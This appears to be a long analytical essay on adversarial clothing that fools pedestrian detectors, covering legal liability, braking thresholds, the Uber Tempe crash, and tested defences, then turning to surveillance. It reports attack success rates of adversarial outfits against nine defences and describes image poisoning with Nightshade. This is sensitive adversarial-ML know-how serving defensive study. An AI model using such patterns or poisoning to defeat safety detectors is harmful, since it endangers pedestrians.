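B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss it would cause. For a whole fleet of cars, P × L is the total loss the precaution is expected to prevent. If making the brakes work for reflective workwear cost $2 million and prevented three injuries costing $1 million each, the carmaker would be negligent not to do it. If a separate fix for adversarial hoodies also cost $2 million but had only a 2% chance of preventing one such injury, the expected benefit would be $20,000, and leaving it out could be reasonable. These numbers are invented to illustrate why Mia's claim would be much stronger if one fix helped both groups.

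American juries can divide responsibility between a driver and a carmaker. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash and the driver 67%. The driver had been using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and had looked away to pick up a phone. Tesla said it would appeal. The case shows that a driver's inattention doesn't automatically clear the company whose system failed to prevent the crash, though it didn't involve adversarial clothing.

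Carmakers often buy detection software from another company. In the EU, Mia could claim the full amount from either company if the software was defective, and leave them to divide the cost. The supplier could defend itself by proving that the carmaker's design or instructions caused the defect, for example because the carmaker required too high a detection threshold. A small supplier can also agree with the carmaker in advance that the carmaker won't try to recover the money from it, though this wouldn't affect Mia's claim.

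Volunteers who publish open-source software outside any business are exempt from the directive, but a carmaker that builds their detector into a car is responsible for the detector's defects. American law is less clear. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe a drone maker that takes a model from academic researchers, converts it to other software and runs it on a commercial cloud service. They could not say who would be liable if an adversarial example made the drone injure someone. In 2018, there was no industry standard for protecting models against such attacks, so courts had little to compare a company's conduct with. Siva Kumar and colleagues also wanted developers to keep logs that would let investigators reconstruct an attack. Without such logs, Mia might never be able to show why the brakes failed.

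### The regulator

Mia would probably lose if she sued the government for approving cars whose brakes it had tested with only one outfit. US law shields federal agencies from claims over policy choices, such as what a safety standard should cover. English courts are reluctant to make public bodies pay for failing to protect people from dangers that someone else created. In *Gorringe v Calderdale* (2004), the House of Lords held that a council wasn't liable to an injured driver for failing to paint a "slow" marking on a road.

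The regulator still affects the outcome, because its standards help courts decide how safe a product should be. In the EU, a product is presumed defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the injury, but passing the required tests doesn't create a presumption that it was safe. Compliance protects a carmaker from liability only if following the rules caused the defect, and no rule requires a car not to brake for someone in a patterned hoodie. In the US, meeting a federal vehicle safety standard doesn't by itself exempt a company from ordinary liability claims.

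### If the car drives itself

If nobody had been driving, Mia would have no careless driver to blame. In Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives the person in the driving seat immunity from many criminal charges over how the car drives itself, with some exceptions. According to the Act's official notes, licensed companies take on this responsibility instead.

*The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*, a guide by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that victims can still claim compensation under the older Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 without proving fault. The car's insurer pays and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the carmaker. This would have helped the claimant in the 2026 slip-road case, who lost because she couldn't prove that the driver was careless. But the insurer can still reduce the payment for contributory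 negligence, so Mia's hoodie would again be an issue.

The 2024 Act also requires the government to set safety principles for automated vehicles, which must aim for at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers. A car that failed to detect Mia in a brightly coloured hoodie would have done worse than such a driver. If her clothes were so dark that a careful human would also have failed to see her, the car might meet the standard, but its insurer would still have to pay.

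### If someone else is hurt

Suppose Leo swerved at the last moment, missed Mia and hit Omar, a cyclist. Omar could claim against Leo's insurer if Leo had been driving badly, and in many countries even if he hadn't. He could also claim against the carmaker if defective brakes had contributed to the crash. Under the EU directive, a third party's conduct doesn't reduce the carmaker's liability to the victim, so Omar would receive the full amount even if Mia's hoodie had helped cause the crash. The carmaker could then try to recover some of that money from Mia under national law.

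Omar could also sue Mia, but the helmet rulings are little help in predicting whether he would win, because they concern what people owe themselves. The German court stressed that the law doesn't forbid people to endanger themselves, and that reducing their damages for contributory fault doesn't mean they broke a duty to anyone else. Omar would need to show that Mia owed him a duty not to wear the hoodie near cars. Pedestrians do owe some duties to others, and one who runs into the road without looking can be liable to a cyclist who crashes to avoid them. If Mia did that, Omar could base his claim on it without relying on the hoodie.

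A claim against Mia based on the hoodie alone would probably fail today, because she couldn't easily foresee that it would affect a car's brakes and injure someone else. If the label had warned her, or if news reports had shown several popular cars hitting dummies wearing the same pattern, a court could reasonably decide otherwise. No ruling covers a closely similar case, so this is an inference from general legal principles.

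### Who should bear the loss?

Many people think responsibility should fall on whoever creates the danger. A car can injure people far more easily than a pedestrian can, so this points to Leo and the carmaker. They could reply that Mia created some of the danger, because the car would have braked if she had worn something else. But this assumes she owed it to them to keep their detector working. Pedestrians had no such duty before AEB existed, and a carmaker can't create one by fitting a camera. The reply is more convincing in Omar's case, because the brakes would have protected him too and he had no say in what Mia wore.

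The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing the cost on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply. A carmaker can test a pattern once and protect everyone who meets that model of car. Mia could have taken off the hoodie before crossing, but she would have given up her privacy at exactly the kind of place where cameras film people, and she had no way of knowing which cars the hoodie would fool. The principle can go badly wrong if it is applied to only one kind of accident. A roadworker could easily avoid the AEB failure by taking off the reflective strips, but would then be in much more danger from human drivers.

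Calabresi's principle therefore favours holding the carmaker responsible for weaknesses it can find and fix, and the seller responsible for warnings. But Zhu and colleagues found no defence that reliably stopped their clothing from fooling detectors. If software can't handle a pattern and extra sensors would be very expensive, the wearer may be the person who can prevent the accident most cheaply.

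A third argument is that those who profit from a risk should pay for it. The carmaker earns money by selling AEB, and the seller by promising to defeat AI. But someone who gives away an identical pattern creates the same danger and earns nothing, and Mia benefits from the hoodie without making money from it. Profit seems a better guide to who can afford insurance than to who did wrong. It is still useful if the aim is to get injured people paid, as it largely is in the French system.

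Mia could also appeal to John Stuart Mill's principle that people may take risks with their own lives but not with other people's. This supports her right to wear the hoodie, though it doesn't show that Leo should pay for harm she knowingly accepted. Critics of the principle would rightly say that her risk is never entirely her own, since Leo may have to live with having seriously injured someone and the public may pay for her treatment. But the same is true of climbing mountains and wearing a black coat, so this objection would justify restricting a great deal of ordinary life. Omar, unlike Mia, never accepted the risk. If she knew that the hoodie made cars miss her and crossed busy roads in it anyway, she would owe him at least part of the cost.

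It seems fairest to make the driver and carmaker pay injured people first, and to reduce Mia's own compensation only if she knew that the hoodie affected cars. Otherwise, a company could make pedestrians pay for a weakness that only its engineers could have discovered.

### Artists, toolmakers and companies that copy pictures

An artist who poisons a picture is much further removed from any accident. Suppose Ana treats a painting with Nightshade and posts it on her website. A company copies it without permission and trains a vision model on it, and a carmaker uses that model in a driverless car. The car later misreads a carnival float and injures someone. Ana would probably owe nothing, because both companies made their own decisions before the accident and she could hardly have foreseen it. The injured person would also have to prove that her picture, among millions, made a difference. The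 EU directive wouldn't help them claim against Ana, because it doesn't treat the content of media files as a product.

The company's unauthorised copying would not by itself excuse Ana if the harm had been foreseeable. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages for a trespasser injured by a shotgun that the owners had rigged to fire in an empty farmhouse. If a trespasser can recover damages from someone who sets a trap, an innocent pedestrian should have at least as good a claim. Ana's case differs because the owners' gun was bound to hurt whoever triggered it, while she only wanted to make her painting useless for training. Someone who poisoned pictures of pedestrians in the hope that cars would fail could not rely on that difference.

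The toolmaker is in a similar position to Ana. A university team that gives away a program is probably not acting commercially, so the directive would not apply to it. An ordinary negligence claim would require proof that the team should have foreseen injuries on the road, and there is little evidence that Nightshade could cause them. A business that sold a poisoning tool and advertised its effect on driving systems would be much more likely to be held liable.

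The company that copied the painting had the best chance to prevent the accident. It chose its training data and could have filtered it, and it profited from the model. If the model was defective, the EU directive would let the injured person claim from the company as the maker of a component, and the company couldn't reduce that claim by blaming Ana. The company couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of its spoiled model, because the directive compensates only people and doesn't cover data used professionally. It could try to sue Ana under national law, but it would first have to explain why it copied her painting without permission and didn't check it for poison.

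## How should a safety system treat what it cannot recognise?

A safety system should treat an object in its path as something it must not hit until it has good evidence otherwise. Hitting a person is so much worse than stopping for nothing that braking makes sense even when the object is probably not a person. The hard part is doing this without stopping so often that the car becomes dangerous or unusable.

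### When to brake

Let p be the probability that the object ahead is a person. Braking when nobody is there costs C_false, and carrying on when somebody is there costs C_hit. The expected cost of braking is (1 − p) × C_false and that of carrying on is p × C_hit, so the car should brake when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_hit)

If hitting a person is 999 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should brake whenever the probability that the object is a person exceeds 1 / (1 + 999), or 0.001. A threshold of 0.5 would make sense only if the two mistakes were equally bad.

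The rule shows that a weak detection in the car's lane, such as a score of 0.31 for someone in a patterned shirt, is too useful to discard. It doesn't justify setting the detector's confidence threshold to 0.001, because a detector's score isn't a reliable probability and nearly all of the 8,400 candidates that YOLO26 produces for each image are background. The car has to estimate p from several frames, its other sensors and the object's position on the road.

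A needless stop is more dangerous when another car is close behind. Suppose a hard stop carries a 2% chance of a rear-end crash that is 100 times as bad as the stop. This adds 2 to the expected harm of braking, whether or not anyone is ahead, and raises the threshold to (1 + 2) / 1,000, or 0.003. If a tailgater raises the chance of a crash to 20%, the threshold becomes 0.021. The car should therefore account for the traffic behind it, but even 0.021 is a small probability.

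Repeated false alarms do harm that is missed when each decision is judged separately. A car that brakes whenever p is just above 0.001 will stop needlessly about 999 times for each person it spares, and its driver may switch the system off. If each needless stop has a 1% chance of causing this, and losing the protection is as bad as 300 needless stops, the expected harm of a false alarm is four times that of the stop itself. That alone would raise the threshold to about 0.004.

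The car can avoid many of these stops by slowing gently first. At 30 mph, one second of mild braking at 2 m/s² shortens the distance it then needs for an emergency stop from about 15 metres to 11. In that second, a camera that takes 20 pictures a second also provides 20 more images for distinguishing a pedestrian from a plastic bag. Unnecessary gentle braking does much less harm than an unnecessary emergency stop, so it is worth doing even when the probability of a pedestrian is lower.

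Some people will stop cars on purpose, as Jason Carr did with the stop-sign T-shirt, and they may do it more often once they learn that cars stop for anything. A higher threshold wouldn't help much, because someone who steps in front of a car to annoy its passengers is still a person in the road, so p is close to 1. Raising the threshold could reduce stops for dummies and thrown objects, but only by making the car slower to brake for real people who are hard to recognise.

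### What happened in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified her as the car approached at about 44 mph:

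| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the next lane and not moving |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
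| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. When a label lasted long enough to build up a new history, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane, so it never predicted that Herzberg would cross. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 6 metres in the 4.4 seconds between the first detection and the emergency. Her successive positions would have shown which way she was going, even without a correct label.

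Uber's software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. Its concern about sudden stops had some basis, since other vehicles had rear-ended its test cars in 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents. The NTSB doesn't say how many of those 25 followed needless braking.

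After that second, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg within its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It hit her at 39 mph. By a rough calculation, braking at the permitted maximum of 7 m/s² from the moment the software recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph, if the brakes had taken effect at once. Pedestrians usually survive a collision at that speed.

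The software was one of several causes. NTSB found that the probable cause was the inattention of the operator, who was streaming a video on a phone and could otherwise have had two to four seconds to respond. It also blamed Uber's weak safety culture, Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The later timeline points to software that kept detecting Herzberg but repeatedly lost her tracking history, then delayed its response. These faults are more specific than the one in an early report, repeated in Sierra Club's *Self-Driving Cars Don’t See Cyclists Either*, that Uber's software had been set to ignore false positives such as a floating plastic bag.

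Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision. In Uber's own simulation, the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was by then testing at no more than 25 mph, so that result may not hold at 45 mph.

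A car should treat an object in its path as an obstacle even before its software has classified it. The labels "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" were all wrong, but they all described things a car should avoid. Software can treat the label as a guess and keep the object's position history when the label changes. Adversarial clothing may hide its wearer in one frame and produce a strange label in the next. Such a pattern would be more dangerous if the system discarded the position history with each new label.

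### Obstacle detection without classes

A safety system can detect anything solid that rises from the road without identifying it as a person, a cow or fallen cargo. This works only if the object differs from the road in shape or distance. Lidar can usually measure that difference directly. A system with a single camera has to estimate it using another neural network, which a pattern might also fool.

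Removing the class names from an existing detector is not enough to make it tell objects from background. *Towards 3D Objectness Learning in an Open World* (2025) reports that this works poorly for detectors that use 3D point data, and stresses the need to find most objects whatever their type. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) describes the same difficulty on roads, where the training labels leave out debris, fallen cargo and building materials.

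Flagging unrecognised objects produces many false alarms. Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026), in *DriveOSS*, drove a car with six cameras and a lidar past chairs, ladders, boxes and other objects that were absent from their models' training data. The models had to label each lidar point and flag those belonging to unknown objects. When the most balanced method caught 95% of the unknown points, it also flagged 32.66% of the known ones. Each test frame had only about 300 unknown points, so false flags far outnumbered correct ones. Adding cameras did not consistently improve the results.

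Not all of these errors would cause needless stops. If the software flags part of a parked lorry as "unknown", the car should avoid it anyway, but a flagged patch of empty road could make it brake unnecessarily. Yan and colleagues tested each frame separately, and many false flags might disappear if the software had to see the same object in several frames before flagging it. Their best method took 68 milliseconds per frame, during which a car at 45 mph travels about 1.4 metres.

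A less demanding option is to keep the ordinary detector and treat its uncertainty as a warning. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) keeps low-confidence detections as possible unknown objects instead of dropping them. In *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2026), a model never recognised animals on the road, but its measured uncertainty rose when they were in front of the car, and another layer of software could use that rise to identify them.

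An uncertainty check should help when a shirt lowers a pedestrian's confidence score from 0.92 to 0.31. It fails if the pattern makes the detector confidently wrong or leaves no candidate box. A pattern designer who knew about the check could try to cause those errors, although someone who only wanted to avoid street cameras would have no reason to.

### Independent sensors and motion

Independent sensors protect a pedestrian if the same clothing rarely defeats all of them. Suppose a pattern defeats a car's camera on 60% of approaches and its lidar misses the wearer on 5%. If the car brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle, it will miss the wearer on 3% of approaches if the failures are unrelated, and on 5% if the camera fails whenever the lidar does. Heavy fog could impair both sensors at once, and Zhu and colleagues designed their printed-and-foil outfit to defeat two kinds of camera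 together.

Extra sensors cost money and produce their own false alarms. They also don't help if the software mishandles their data. The Uber car had a lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras, and they detected Herzberg in plenty of time.

A separate braking system might have compensated for that software. The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking (AEB), but Uber switched it off when Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had not been designed to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. In simulations that assumed perfect sensors, Volvo found that its AEB would have avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Uber later moved its radars to another frequency and settled which system had priority, so keeping an independent braking system was possible but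 took engineering work.

Motion is useful because a printed pattern doesn't stop its wearer from moving. *Data collection from highways* (2026) describes a vehicle counter that uses background subtraction, which compares each picture with the usual scene and marks whatever has changed. This method needs no trained model of a car or person, but it relies on a fixed camera, because the whole picture changes when the camera is in a moving car. Software in a car would first have to work out how the road should appear to move and then look for anything that moves differently.

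An object on a collision course can be surprisingly hard to find this way, because it may stay in almost the same place in the picture and simply grow. Software can measure that growth. If an object's height in the picture is s and its rate of growth is g, the time until the car reaches it is roughly

t = s / g

A figure 40 pixels tall that grows by 10 pixels a second is about 4 seconds from reaching the camera, whether it is a pedestrian or a signpost. The estimate assumes a steady speed and an outline the system can trace. It is poor at long range, where the figure may grow by less than a pixel between frames. Spray or swirling leaves could also cause false alarms. A boldly patterned shirt might make the estimate easier because it gives the system more detail to track.

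### Nine defences against one outfit

Two further approaches try to fix the person detector itself. Adversarial training trains it on misleading examples, while patch detection looks for suspicious areas of the image and suppresses or removes them. Both have done well against small printed patches. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested both against a pattern that covers most of the body.

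The team first optimised a pattern on a simulated person to fool three versions of the detector Faster R-CNN at once: one without a defence, one with adversarial training and one that limits unusually strong signals inside the network. They then printed it on a shirt and trousers and filmed two actors turning in front of a camera. The outfit counted as successful if the detector drew no "person" box that scored above 0.5 and overlapped the actor closely enough. It succeeded in 96.1% of images against the undefended detector and in at least 64.8% against each of the nine defended ones.

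The table compares that outfit with clothes tuned only on the undefended detector. The last column gives average precision in a simulation with harmless random patterns. This accuracy score, out of 100, falls when the detector misses people or draws false boxes.

| Defence | Clothes tuned on the undefended detector | Clothes tuned on three detectors | Accuracy with harmless patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
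| None | 96.09% | 96.09% | 88.52 |
| Adversarial training | 5.47% | 64.84% | 93.72 |
| IDBD: filters areas with unusually dense detail | 25.00% | 69.53% | 88.31 |
| UDF: adds a protective frame to the image | 72.66% | 81.25% | 73.25 |
| LGS: smooths sharp changes in colour | 28.12% | 82.81% | 89.21 |
| Jedi: finds dense detail and paints over it | 78.91% | 87.50% | 88.65 |
| APE: finds patches and limits their signals | 92.19% | 94.53% | 88.31 |
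| SAC: finds patches and removes them | 96.09% | 96.09% | 48.46 |
| NAPGuard: finds patches with a trained detector | 96.09% | 96.09% | 87.35 |
| FNC: limits strong signals throughout the network | 95.31% | 98.44% | 89.05 |

The middle column matters most for a determined attacker, but the first may be more relevant for an ordinary wearer. Someone who buys a shirt to avoid street cameras hasn't tuned it against a carmaker's defence, and adversarial training cut the success rate of such clothes from 96.09% to 5.47%. A defence that an expert can break could therefore still prevent most accidental failures. The evidence comes from only two actors and one type of detector, so it can't guarantee this, but it gives carmakers a good reason to try adversarial training.

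Adversarial training relies on future patterns resembling the training examples in some useful way. The model in this test was trained on faint noise spread over whole pictures, not on clothing, so a model trained on clothing might do better. The training also takes extra computing time. The model did worse at longer distances, which Zhang and colleagues link to its difficulty with small objects. This is a serious drawback for a car, which needs to detect people while they are still far away.

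Patch detectors are designed for patches that look different from their surroundings and occupy a limited area, but whole-body clothing covers a large area. Some of these detectors identify patches by their dense detail, which many ordinary things, such as advertisements and floral dresses, also have. Even FNC, which doesn't depend on finding a patch, stopped helping in a separate simulation when the printed patch was 1.5 times as wide and high and tuned to the defence.

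The tests took place a few metres from the camera, and success against most defences fell with distance. Nobody tested the outfit with a car. A threshold below 0.5 might also have detected some of the missed actors.

### Why removing the pattern can hide the person

Removing a suspicious area from an image may erase the best evidence that a person is there if the area covers most of their body, though it makes sense for a sticker on a wall. SAC's removal step cut the detector's accuracy from 88.52 to 48.46 for people in harmless patterned clothes, so the defence endangered people whom the detector would otherwise have found.

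A car should instead treat a suspicious patch in its path as a possible person. If only one in twenty such patches belongs to a person and the rest are packaging, posters or rubbish, p is 0.05, which is 50 times the basic braking threshold. Software that deletes the patch and finds nothing else acts as if p were zero.

*DetectorGuard* (2021) is closer to this fail-safe approach. For the objects its guarantee covers, it must either detect part of the object or raise an alert. An alert protects people only if the car responds by slowing down and checking its other sensors. Pranksters could also trigger alerts with a sticker. The car can limit this by ignoring patches outside its path, and by driving on when lidar or another reliable sensor confirms that a patch lies flat on the road.

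### What certified defences guarantee

The defences in the clothing test had worked in earlier experiments, but they came with no proof that a better attack would fail. Certified defences come with such a proof for a stated kind of attack. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) provides one by blanking out parts of the picture.

Their program draws evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blanks one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then swaps sides. If a pedestrian has a small adversarial patch on the chest, the program can blank everything above a horizontal line just below the patch, and the detector may then find the person from the legs alone. The program adds these detections to those from the original image and removes duplicates.

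The proof applies to one object and one class of attack at a time, such as any square patch that covers 1% of the image. If, for every possible patch position, the detector still finds the object in at least one blanked picture, no patch of that size can hide it. Finding the object only requires placing a correctly labelled box over part of it. Xiang and colleagues certified two to six times as many objects as DetectorGuard, which had certified only about 10% of objects on one standard dataset, even with a small patch far from the object.

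Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by only about 1%, but the method needs a lot of computing. Ten vertical and ten horizontal lines produce 40 blanked pictures, or 41 with the original. If the car processes these one after another at 20 milliseconds each, a single frame takes 0.82 seconds, and a car at 45 mph travels over 16 metres in that time. Parallel hardware would reduce the delay but cost more.

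The guarantee mainly concerns a single patch that leaves some of the object uncovered. Xiang and colleagues consider larger patches meaningless because even a human couldn't find a completely hidden object. That is true of a board held in front of someone, but a patterned shirt and trousers can cover most of the body and people will still see the wearer. Whichever side of the picture the program blanks, the part of the wearer left in view still has the pattern on it.

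More recent work has similar limits. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends guarantees to pictures that earlier methods couldn't certify, including some that the model misclassifies. The method guarantees a warning for harmful patched versions of a certified picture, but it doesn't determine how the car should respond. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which certifies models that list the objects in a picture without locating them, guarantees 56% precision when it finds half of the objects, so it may miss the other half, and nearly half of what it reports may be wrong. A carmaker could use such a defence as one layer of protection against stickers, but it would be wrong to advertise it as a guarantee against adversarial clothing.

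### Thresholds that depend on location

Detectors find people less reliably in some parts of a scene than in others. In *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras*, Shams, Nassi and colleagues (2025) recorded these differences at three busy street locations and proposed a correction. Their software maps the average "person" score at each point, then divides each new score by the average for the area inside the detection box. A score of 0.3 becomes 0.75 in a distant corner where people average 0.4, but 0.33 in an area where they average 0.9.

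With the strongest detector, the correction raised the share of people found from 93% to 96%, while false detections rose from 19% to 22% of the empty areas tested. With a weaker detector, it raised the share of people found from 18% to 72%, and false detections rose from 5% to 19%. The researchers had used the weaker detector to choose the people for the test, so the test excluded anyone it missed at that stage.

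The method assumes a fixed camera, similar lighting and an unchanged detector. It isn't designed to withstand adversarial patterns, and Shams and colleagues leave vehicles to future work. A car could use a related idea by lowering its threshold near schools or in parts of the image where its camera performs poorly. But the Tempe crash shows the danger of using location to reduce caution. Herzberg was crossing away from a crosswalk, and Uber's software didn't account for pedestrians doing that.

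### Which standards apply to such clothing

Engineers could classify a patterned shirt as a difficult road condition, an attack or a weakness in an AI model. The choice affects which team deals with it and what tests they run.

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers dangers that arise when a car's systems work as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. It calls whatever sets off the failure a triggering condition. Low sun and reflective workwear are examples, and patterned clothing also qualifies. Once carmakers know that people buy it, they can reasonably foresee that their cars will encounter it. Under this approach, whether or not the wearer has done anything wrong, engineers would estimate how often it occurs, test the car with it, and then improve the system or restrict where it may operate.

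The same standard excludes cybersecurity threats, which other standards cover, chiefly ISO/SAE 21434 (2021). Engineers using ISO/SAE 21434 identify what an attacker could do, how much damage it would cause and how feasible it is. To judge feasibility, they may consider the time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the car that the attacker would need. This method suits someone who wears a pattern to make cars crash, but it suits an ordinary buyer less well, because the standard describes an attack as a series of deliberate actions and the buyer has taken none against the car.

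Adversarial clothing can easily go unanalysed under either standard. The pattern is a deliberate attack on a street camera, but its effect on a car is accidental. A safety team might pass it to the cybersecurity team because it is "adversarial", and the cybersecurity team might pass it back because no one is attacking the car. The sensible solution is to analyse it under both standards and make one team responsible for the result.

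ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It builds on existing safety standards and covers areas including training data, robustness and monitoring after release. A carmaker could use it to require that the detector find pedestrians whatever is printed on their clothes, then gather data and test results as evidence that it does. All three documents mainly describe how to manage risk. None sets a maximum miss rate for patterned clothing, so a company could follow them and still sell a car that fails with some patterns.

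The EU's AI Act addresses adversarial examples more explicitly, but little of it applies directly to cars. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be guarded against adversarial examples, but Article 2 exempts AI covered by the EU's vehicle-approval laws from most of the Act, including Article 15. Instead, the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain new vehicle rules. Article 15 therefore applies directly to a high-risk system that identifies people on the street, but not to a car's pedestrian detector.

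### Why the wearer's intent should not change the response

A car usually has a second or two to decide whether to brake, and even a perfect pattern detector couldn't show why someone put on a shirt. The wearer may be avoiding police cameras, may have borrowed the shirt from a friend, or may like the colours.

The car should make almost the same decision even if injuries to saboteurs didn't count at all, a harsh view that few people would accept. If one in a hundred people in such clothing is a saboteur, the expected loss from hitting a wearer falls from 999 to about 989, and the braking threshold rises from 0.001 to 0.00101. If half of the wearers were saboteurs, the threshold would be about 0.002.

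A car should stop even for people who are deliberately blocking it, because driving on could kill someone for what may be a minor offence or no offence at all. A better objection to always stopping is that it rewards people who want to stop the car. If someone repeatedly blocks a robotaxi, passengers lose time and may feel threatened. People vandalised Uber's stationary test cars twice before the Tempe crash. The car should record the obstruction, call for help and let the police deal with it. It can also lock its doors, or leave by another route if the way is clear.

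Reducing protection for suspected attackers would also endanger innocent people. An attacker could give the suspicious pattern to someone else or print it on a popular jacket. False matches would put others at risk, possibly including roadworkers, whose clothing already confuses some cars.

Signs of deliberate interference can still be useful if they make the car more careful. Someone who has just jumped in front of one car may do it again, so the next car should slow down earlier. If a person wears a picture of a stop sign, the software may decide the sign isn't real, but it should still treat the wearer as a pedestrian. Investigators can later use the car's recordings to consider intent when they decide whether to report an attack or redesign the detector.

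## Can people stay hidden from surveillance and visible to safety systems?

People can probably hide their identity from some cameras and still be visible to a car. Hiding their presence is much harder to reconcile with road safety, because street cameras and cars often detect people with the same kind of software. If engineers improve a detector so that cars brake for someone in a patterned shirt, a street camera running the same detector can find that person too.

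### One detector, two customers

Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training can make a detector much better at finding people in patterned clothes, as long as nobody has tuned the clothes to fool that detector. If a carmaker trained a detector this way and published it, a police force could download it and get the same benefit. Training meant to make cars brake for someone in Weckert's shirt might then also stop the shirt from hiding them at Kottbusser Tor.

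Albert and colleagues warn that making machine learning harder to fool can suppress dissent. They start from the scholar James C. Scott's account of how states made societies legible by replacing complicated local customs with standard records that central officials could read. Face recognition makes a crowd legible in the same way. Security researchers call anyone who interferes with it an attacker, a term that includes pro-democracy protesters as well as criminals. In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced that machine learning must be "incapable of being deceived", without specifying who might try to deceive it.

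Albert and colleagues describe a hypothetical arms race, which they concede may seem far-fetched. Protesters wear masks, so the state adopts software that recognises partly covered faces. The protesters switch to adversarial clothing, and the state hardens its software with a publicly available toolkit. When they try 3D-printed glasses, the state stops relying on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk. The protesters end up under more invasive surveillance than they started with.

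Albert and colleagues want companies to turn away customers with poor human rights records and to refuse to harden systems against evasion by protesters. A supplier could follow this rule and still harden a carmaker's detector. But the rule can't stop anyone from downloading an open model, and Albert and colleagues admit that voluntary commitments have had limited success in restraining the spyware industry. Their suggestion that systems log attacks could backfire, because a log kept at a demonstration would list the people who had tried to hide.

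Their case study is face recognition, which a car doesn't need in order to brake. They don't account for the harm that leaving pedestrian detectors weak would do to people, including roadworkers and children.

### Finding a body is not naming a person

A carmaker could reasonably answer worries about face recognition by pointing out that its detector locates people without identifying them. Researchers can make pedestrian detection more robust without making face recognition harder to fool, and a protester whose face doesn't match any database stays anonymous even when every camera on the street detects them.

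The reply is weaker for surveillance that only has to detect people. For a loitering alert, an operator marks an area of the picture, such as a shop doorway, and sets a time limit, such as three minutes. The software detects each person in the area, tracks them from frame to frame and alerts a guard if anyone stays longer. The software doesn't have to identify anyone, because the guard can walk over and ask for a name. People who sleep rough or have nowhere else to meet would trigger many of these alerts without having done anything wrong. A robust detector would make the alerts harder to escape.

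Robust detection usually helps cars more than street cameras. Patterned clothes often fail to hide their wearer for a whole clip, and a camera operator may need only one detection. The operator can also watch the recording later, while a car may have less than two seconds to react. Loitering alerts are an exception, because a tracker that keeps losing someone has to restart its timer. A shirt that works in most frames could therefore prevent the alert, and a better detector would remove that protection.

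### Robotaxis as witnesses

A robotaxi uses cameras to avoid hitting people, and those cameras also film everyone it passes. By 2022, San Francisco police were telling officers in a training document that the cars are "recording their surroundings continuously" and that investigators had already used their footage several times. Vice published the document in *San Francisco Police Are Using Driverless Cars as Mobile Surveillance Cameras*.

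Bloomberg then looked for court records and found nine search warrants for Waymo footage in San Francisco and Arizona's Maricopa County, and one for footage from its rival Cruise (*Eyes everywhere*, republished by The Star, 2023). There may have been others under seal. The police were investigating crimes including a murder, burglaries, hit-and-runs and an attempted kidnapping. In Chandler, Arizona, police used a warrant to ask Waymo to search its database for any of its cars that had been near a collision, according to Phoenix New Times. One of them had filmed a vehicle that matched the suspect's.

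The footage has been useful in only some cases. In the murder case, Waymo's cars had not filmed the suspect's car. In Mesa, Arizona, a teenager reported that a man had tried to force her into his vehicle, but the Waymo video contradicted her account and the detective closed the case. 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car* describes a later case in which Los Angeles police posted a clip of a hit-and-run on YouTube and asked the public to help identify the driver.

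Nobody outside the company knows how common such requests are now. Google received nearly 290,000 government requests for user information in the first half of 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026), but that total covers all its platforms, not just Waymo. During protests in Los Angeles that year, demonstrators vandalised Waymo cars, apparently because they feared that police could use the video, though there is no evidence that police did.

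A company can also contact the police on its own initiative. In July 2026, two 15-year-olds were allegedly drinking in a Waymo and firing toy guns from it in San Mateo, California. According to the police, Waymo's systems detected the behaviour, and the company disabled the car and called the police.

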